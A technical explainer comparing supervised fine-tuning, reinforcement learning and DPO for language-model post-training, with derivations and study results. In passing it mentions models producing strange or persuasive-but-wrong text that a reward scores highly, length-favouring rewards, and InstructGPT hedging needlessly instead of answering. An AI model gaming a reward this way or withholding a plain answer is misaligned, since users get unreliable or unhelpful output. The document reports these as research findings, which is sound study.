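# Reinforcement learning after pre-training: how it differs from supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and what it did for reasoning models

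## Background: examples, rewards and the model as a policy

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. Post-training consists of the shorter rounds of training that follow, which turn the text predictor into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and completes tasks. It relies mainly on three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers, gives each one a score called the reward, and adjusts the model according to those scores.

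RL drew wide attention with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, two models that write long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Their developers credited RL with that reasoning. How much RL contributed is disputed, because a pre-trained model has already learned from many examples of worked reasoning, and later training may only make the model use it more often. Lambert (2026) calls this explanation the elicitation view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. He accepts it for light post-training but doubts it for models whose developers now spend heavily on RL.

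### The base model and the probability of an answer

A network that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This process does not distinguish questions from answers. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, replied with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

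Next-token probabilities fix the probability of a whole answer. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable parameters. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

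An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Any particular long answer is very improbable, even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Training code therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the RL term for a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action can be the whole answer, so the model itself is the policy. This is an unusually simple kind of RL, because the model gives one answer to a prompt, receives one reward, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. A program learning to play a video game, by contrast, makes thousands of moves, each of which changes the situation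 it faces next.

### Supervised fine-tuning: raising the probability of a given answer

SFT starts from a dataset of prompts with an answer attached to each. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the example's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For the three-token answer above, the loss is about 1.02, of which the token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every token of the example probability 1. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula as pre-training but different data. It also adds what Lambert calls prompt masking, in which developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

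The formula requires an example answer. A person or a stronger model can write it, or developers can sample answers from the model itself and discard the bad ones. In each case, the loss treats the answer as the text to reproduce. Training therefore raises the probability of any mistakes in the example. It also pulls the model towards the example's method, even when the model would have reached the right result another way.

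Another weakness of SFT is that errors can compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens SFT to behavior cloning, the older practice of training a robot or a driving system on recordings of an expert. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore put it in a position that no example covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

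### Reinforcement learning: raising the probability of what scored well

RL needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no answers to copy. The model samples an answer, a reward function $r(x, y)$ turns the answer into a number, and training seeks the parameters that make the average number as high as possible. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before RL began:

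$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers sampled from the current model. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, training can lead the model to produce strange text that scores well. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models nevertheless switch the penalty off.

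The average reward is a sum over all possible answers of probability times reward. To increase it, training must know how the sum changes when the parameters change, which is its gradient. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the whole sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

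$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

There are too many possible answers to list, so we sample a few from the model and average over those. This estimate is the policy gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the web version of the book's chapter on these algorithms, Lambert describes it as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely and a number measuring how good the answer was.

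The raw reward is a noisy choice for that number. Suppose an easy prompt earns a reward of 1 nearly every time and a hard one almost never does. What matters is whether an answer did better or worse than usual for its prompt, so most algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. The difference is the advantage, $A$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \text{average over samples of } A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

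The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which is either subtracted from the reward or included as a separate term. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. If a model gives eight answers to one mathematics problem, two of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. With this average as the baseline, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The update therefore raises the log-probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, but by less. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, computes its baseline from a group of answers in roughly this way.

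In these formulas, the reward is only a number that multiplies another term. Training uses the gradient of the model's log-probability, not of the reward, so the reward function need not be differentiable or even a formula. It can be a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, a set of software tests that pass or fail, or a person's verdict. SFT cannot train directly on such a signal, because a failed test provides no text to imitate.

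The SFT and RL updates are very similar, since both follow the gradient of a log-probability. SFT takes its text from a dataset and gives every example the same weight, while RL takes text from the model and gives it a weight that can be large, small or negative. Jiang and colleagues formalize this similarity by treating SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward is zero unless the sampled answer matches the example exactly.

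This freedom makes RL depend on what the model already does. If all eight answers in the example are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on a toy task in which a model earned its reward only by producing one particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, produced the line about 3.5% of the time at the start and learned it after a plateau of some 40 training steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A denser reward, which gave partial credit for text close to the line, could teach even a behavior that the starting model almost never showed. Quoting a film is very different from proving a theorem, and the threshold must depend on how many answers each step samples, but in general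 a reward given only for full success can strengthen only what the model sometimes produces.

### Whose text, and which direction of KL

Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current version of the model, and off-policy when it comes from a person, another model, or an older version of the same model. SFT on human-written answers is off-policy. The basic policy gradient is on-policy because it averages over the current model's samples. The term "on-policy" is used more loosely outside RL. In work on preference data, as Lambert explains, it also covers answers that a model generated before the training stage began.

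The difference between copying and sampling reappears in the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken over the first distribution. If $P$ is the target and $Q$ is the model, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the forward KL and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the reverse KL. Suppose a problem has two solutions and the target gives each a probability of one half.

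| Model's probabilities for the two solutions | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability of a solution in the target approaches zero. Reverse KL can stay finite when the model drops a solution, because it is averaged over the model's own samples, which never include that solution.

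Minimizing the SFT loss over a dataset amounts to minimizing the forward KL from the data to the model. The RL objective with its penalty corresponds to a reverse KL, as Lambert derives, and the target is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

If a reference model solves a problem 2% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the ideal policy solves it about 5% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 75% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which can make an unlikely answer almost certain. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the ideal policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, a language model gives hardly any text a probability of exactly zero, so the formula sets no firm ceiling on what RL can reach. The obstacle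 in a real training run is finding the improbable answer by sampling.

### Chain of thought and pass@k

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model asked how many apples it has now can answer immediately, or it can first write that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. It then predicts each next token from text that includes these intermediate results. Researchers first prompted models to reason this way by giving them worked examples or telling them to think step by step.

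To teach reasoning, SFT needs examples that include the reasoning as well as the answer. RL can use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. The simplest algorithms then give every token in the response, including the reasoning, the same advantage. A detour, a check or a change of plan becomes more likely if responses containing it tend to reach a good result, even if no one has written an example of it. A faulty step also becomes more likely if it appears in a response that happens to reach the right answer.

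Whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable depends on how many attempts one allows. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@k the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. For independent attempts at one problem,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - \text{pass@1})^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is about 99.4%, because the probability of failing 256 times in a row is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6%. The same problem can therefore look nearly out of reach or nearly solved, depending on how many attempts are counted. The number of samples also affects how often RL has a success to learn from. On this problem, eight samples contain at least one success about 15% of the time, and 64 samples do about 73% of the time.

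Estimating pass@k takes some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting a measured success rate into the formula gives values that are consistently too low. The remedy is to draw a larger number of samples $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible sets of $k$ that contain at least one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

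*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 samples are correct. Pass@1 is therefore 0.25. For pass@10, the simple formula gives 0.944 and the unbiased one gives 0.948. The difference is small here but matters more when successes are rare.

Two models with the same average pass@1 on a benchmark can differ widely in how many problems they solve when given more attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If another model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 50%.

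### InstructGPT: the first standard pipeline

OpenAI used these tools to make GPT-3 follow instructions before anyone applied them to reasoning at scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT. The three steps used to train it became the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier work had tried on narrower tasks such as summarizing text. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

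In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI used SFT to train GPT-3 on them, with about 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the model began to overfit, and its loss on held-out examples got worse. Further passes still improved the ratings that people gave its answers, so Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes.

The second step replaced writing with judging. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the models. A separate network of 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score such that the preferred answer $y_w$ of a pair came out above the other, $y_l$. The loss for one pair is

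$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a predicted preference of 50%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

The third step was RL on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model supplying the reward and a KL penalty holding the policy near the SFT model. The algorithm was PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Sampling is expensive, and PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples instead of one. After the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio $\rho$ of the action's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio:

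$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the batch's updates once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. PPO usually also trains a value model, a second network that provides the baseline by estimating the expected reward partway through an answer.

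InstructGPT's gains were large for the computing power involved. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to the SFT-only model about 73% of the time. The 73% figure better measures what the comparisons and RL added to the demonstrations. The RL run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

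The reward model in this pipeline predicts which answer a labeler would prefer, and labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their approval overlaps with correctness. On tasks where the prompt contained all the needed information, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the reward doesn't depend on any check of facts or calculations, so a persuasive wrong answer can score higher than a correct one that is clumsily written. The reward also reflects the labelers' habits. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, which led labelers to favor hedged answers and the reward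 model to learn the same preference.

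## Direct preference optimization: training on pairs of answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline used a reward model, a sampling loop and PPO to turn people's comparisons into a better policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, in one stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the RLHF objective has a solution simple enough to rewrite as a loss on pairs of answers. Developers can minimize this loss on a dataset collected beforehand, much as in SFT. DPO spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute, and some pipelines, such as Tülu 3, use it as a stage before RL.

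### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the RL objective with its KL penalty. For one prompt, both terms fit under a single average over the policy's answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. In full, with the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

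$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

To see why this policy is the best one, use the formula to replace $r$ in the objective. The result is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

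This solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem 2% of the time, and the best policy at $\beta = 0.2$ solves it about 75% of the time. The first term of the formula is then about 0.73 for each right answer and −0.27 for each wrong one. The difference between these values is 1, which equals the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

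Differences in reward are all that comparisons depend on. InstructGPT's reward model already used this rule, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. Now put the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

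$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

The logarithm in $\hat r$ is the answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. This log-ratio times $\beta$ serves as the answer's reward, so the language model is also its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

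DPO's derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices. If a group of labelers prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. RLHF usually has the same limitation, because it makes the same assumption when it fits a reward model.

### The gradient and the first results

The gradient of the loss has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

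Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front sets how strong the push is. It is 0.5 at the start, about 0.95 when the rejected answer's reward is 3 points higher than the preferred answer's, and about 0.05 when it is 3 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate into producing meaningless text.

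"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. In another task, a 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

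These results established DPO as a serious alternative, but they depend on how well the PPO runs worked. For a dialogue task, Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings that made it beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO. None of the tasks required the model to find a correct answer to a hard problem.

### When both answers lose probability

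The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because both log-ratios are zero. If training lowers the preferred answer's log-ratio to −2 and the rejected one's to −6, the gap is 4 and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$. The preferred answer is then only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about 0.0025 times.

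The loss would be the same if the rejected answer had kept its probability and the preferred one had become 55 times as likely. It also doesn't control which answers gain the probability that these two lose. If the preferred answer began at 20% and the rejected one at 30%, they are now at 2.7% and 0.07%, and all the other answers, which no one has judged, have risen from a combined 50% to 97%.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They reproduced it with a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of that probability went to "Yes". Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer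 "Yes" to "No", also lost nearly all its probability for the exact token "Yes", but mostly to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

This happens because of how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and a token becomes likely when its vector points the same way as the model's internal state. A DPO update on a single-token pair moves that state along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, including whatever marks them as negative, so subtracting one from the other cancels that shared part and can leave a difference that points towards "Yes".

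For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states as it reads each answer. The score is $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those states over the preferred and rejected answers. They tested it by training on subsets of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset. Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred answers' log-probability more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it.

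The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labeled refusals as better, and trained the model with DPO to refuse. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favor the other, and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability, also prevented it but increased refusals less. The model wrote these answers itself, so generating the data from the model once, before training, does not remove the problem.

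In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. A language model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Pushing one option down raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. Suppose three options have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the 1% option. After one step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle option has lost about half its probability, although it was not the target. If the same step pushes down the 90% option instead, the probabilities become about 88.2%, 10.7% and 1.1%, so both other options gain.

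This matters for DPO because people often train on pairs that another model or a person wrote. The rejected answer is then likely to be one that the model would rarely have produced, and squeezing is strongest for such answers. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of answers during such training and found that none became more likely. The probability had gone to whatever output was already most likely, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO runs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern for code. DPO lowered the probability of all the tracked answers, while SFT raised the probability of the preferred one.

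Razin and colleagues' low-similarity pairs show that DPO does not always make preferred answers less likely, contrary to an analysis recounted in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which concluded that this was inevitable. Razin and colleagues also note that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the upward and downward parts of the DPO gradient and suggests that the downward part, which makes rejected answers less likely, may help DPO generalize better than SFT. The risk is not unique to DPO, because RL also pushes down answers with a negative advantage. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis from DPO to GRPO and describes a related effect there.

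### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

A fixed dataset makes displacement hard to correct. If training moves probability to a third answer, the loss has no term for that answer, however bad it is. In RL, the model would soon sample the answer, the reward function would score it, and the next update would lower its probability. RL also estimates the KL penalty on the model's current output, while DPO compares the model with the reference only on the answers in the dataset. A model trained with DPO can therefore drift far from the reference on text that no pair covers.

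Training on fixed pairs also rules out exploration. Standard DPO doesn't generate or score new answers during training, so it cannot discover a solution better than those in its dataset and then reinforce it. The pairs can include good answers that the model would hardly ever write, but these are difficult to learn from. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues, for models that describe images, that DPO cannot teach an answer that the reference model gives almost no probability. As with RL, this is a practical difficulty rather than a strict limit. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar but softer view, describing preference training on fixed data as mostly reshaping behavior that the model can already reach.

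The DPO loss does not require fixed pairs, however. A developer can sample several answers from the current model, score them, pair a good one with a bad one, apply the DPO update and sample again. Each update raises the log-probability of one fresh sample and lowers that of another with equal weight, much like a policy gradient with two opposite advantages. This method, called online DPO, is effectively RL, and it lets researchers test whether the loss or the sampling matters more.

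Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues ran that test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They varied how often they gave the latest parameters to the copy of the model that generates answers. In offline DPO they never updated this copy, so all the answers came from the starting model. In online DPO they updated it after every training step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They compared these with GRPO, R1's algorithm, which they also ran online.

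On mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one. DPO skipped any problem whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, since they could not form a pair. Such a problem gives GRPO no training signal either. On chat prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

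| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The mathematics columns give the percentage of correct answers after training on mathematics. The other two give scores on chat benchmarks after training on chat prompts, with versions of GPT-4 as the judge. Online DPO and GRPO are within a point of each other on mathematics, which is about the size of the statistical error, and each scores higher on one of the chat benchmarks. Offline DPO scores well below both in every column. Its pairs came from the same starting model and the same scorers, so the gap arises because its samples were not regenerated as the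 model trained. The samples do not have to come from the latest version of the model, since refreshing the generator only every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500.

Other measurements in this experiment also suggest that the results depended on sampling rather than the loss. The preferred answers did not become much less likely during online and semi-online DPO, and adding an SFT term, a common remedy for displacement, did not help. With both losses, online training on mathematics made the model's next-token probabilities much more concentrated, which can leave a model with fewer alternatives to explore.

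Sampling new answers during training improves only what the scorer measures. Online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The reward model also gave long answers higher scores, and the trained models' answers grew longer. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they may not carry over to the much larger RL runs behind reasoning models. They do show that offline DPO's disadvantage against RL does not come mainly from its formula.

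### Why sampling helps when it adds no human judgments

It is puzzling that fresh samples help when a learned reward model scores them, because that model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses. Scoring more sampled answers adds no human judgments, and processing data cannot create information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact.

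They then tested for the gap with Pythia models that summarized Reddit posts. Offline and online training used the same starting model, comparisons, DPO loss and settings. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and paired the top one with the bottom one. Online training still produced a higher win rate, by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO even improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same comparisons.

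Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. More gradient steps did not account for it, since both versions took the same number. Extra prompts did not make the optimization easier either, since nearly tripling the number used for online training barely changed the result. Offline methods' weaker control of the distance from the reference model probably contributes, but online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to that model helps little.

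They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn a good rule from limited comparisons, and RL then needs to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to learn the policy, which is more complicated, directly from the pairs. As evidence, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger reward models did. Ordinary reward models also predicted unseen comparisons better than the rewards implied by DPO.

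Under this theory, online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online training gained about 1 percentage point at most. When the reward counted words that matched a particular human-written summary, which a judge can know only by memorizing it, online training gained nothing. Both results fit the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. Sampling has little to explore when summaries are two words long, and a reward that is hard to learn produces a poor scorer. Either problem could shrink the gain from online training, even if the theory is wrong about why it usually helps.

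The puzzle also mostly disappears when a program checks the answers. A mathematics checker does not learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so it gives each new attempt a correct label that was not in the original data. Sampling new answers then adds information as well as improving the search, an advantage of online training that the theorem does not cover.

### Complete recipes compared

Developers choose between complete training recipes, which differ in data, amount of training and loss. Neither DPO nor GRPO always performs better when such recipes are compared. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on school mathematics. DPO used about 1,200 fixed pairs of answers. GRPO used a similar number of problems, sampled four answers to each, and rewarded correct results and proper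 format.

| Model size | DPO accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 billion | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 billion | 74.0% | 75.5% |

The test had only 200 questions, so the difference at 14 billion parameters is three questions. The 3-billion-parameter models did worse than the smallest ones under both methods, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to using the same training settings at every size. GRPO's large lead at 7 billion may have a similar cause, so the table is weak evidence of how the methods would compare if both were carefully tuned.

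The study was mainly about faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.49 against DPO's 0.31 on a test of whether the reasoning logically implied a reference explanation, and 0.75 against 0.58 when another model rated the reasoning's coherence and correctness. Both measures reward good explanations, and a model could score well on them even if its written steps had little influence on its answer. The results therefore support the claim that GRPO's reasoning looks better than DPO's more strongly than the claim that it is more faithful.

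DPO produced the largest gain in an audit of context grounding, the ability to follow information in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorized. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares nine training recipes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The test questions were ones the model could answer from memory, each paired with a passage that gave a different answer. Among replies that gave one of the two answers, the starting model followed the passage 55.8% of the time. DPO raised this by 8.7 percentage points, SFT on conflicting examples by 6.2, and five GRPO recipes by 0.4 to 3.6. On a benchmark that matched DPO's training data, DPO raised the scores of five models by 36 to 60 points, to above 94% for each.

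DPO had a considerable advantage here, because its 4,500 pairs contrasted following the passage with ignoring it. Four of the five GRPO recipes trained on ordinary questions, with rewards that did not directly target conflicts. The basic GRPO recipe still raised the model's score on ordinary questions from 0.44 to 0.56, while DPO left that score unchanged and lowered the scores of some other models.

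The fifth GRPO recipe did reward the answer in the passage, but it gained only 0.8 points, probably because the model rarely gave that answer during training and so had few rewarded answers to learn from. But when Gupta and Gupta first used SFT to make such answers more common, the GRPO recipe they then applied still added almost nothing. Their GRPO runs lasted only 200 steps, and they cite other work in which RL improved grounding with rewards that scored the use of evidence.

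## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: all three methods in one pipeline

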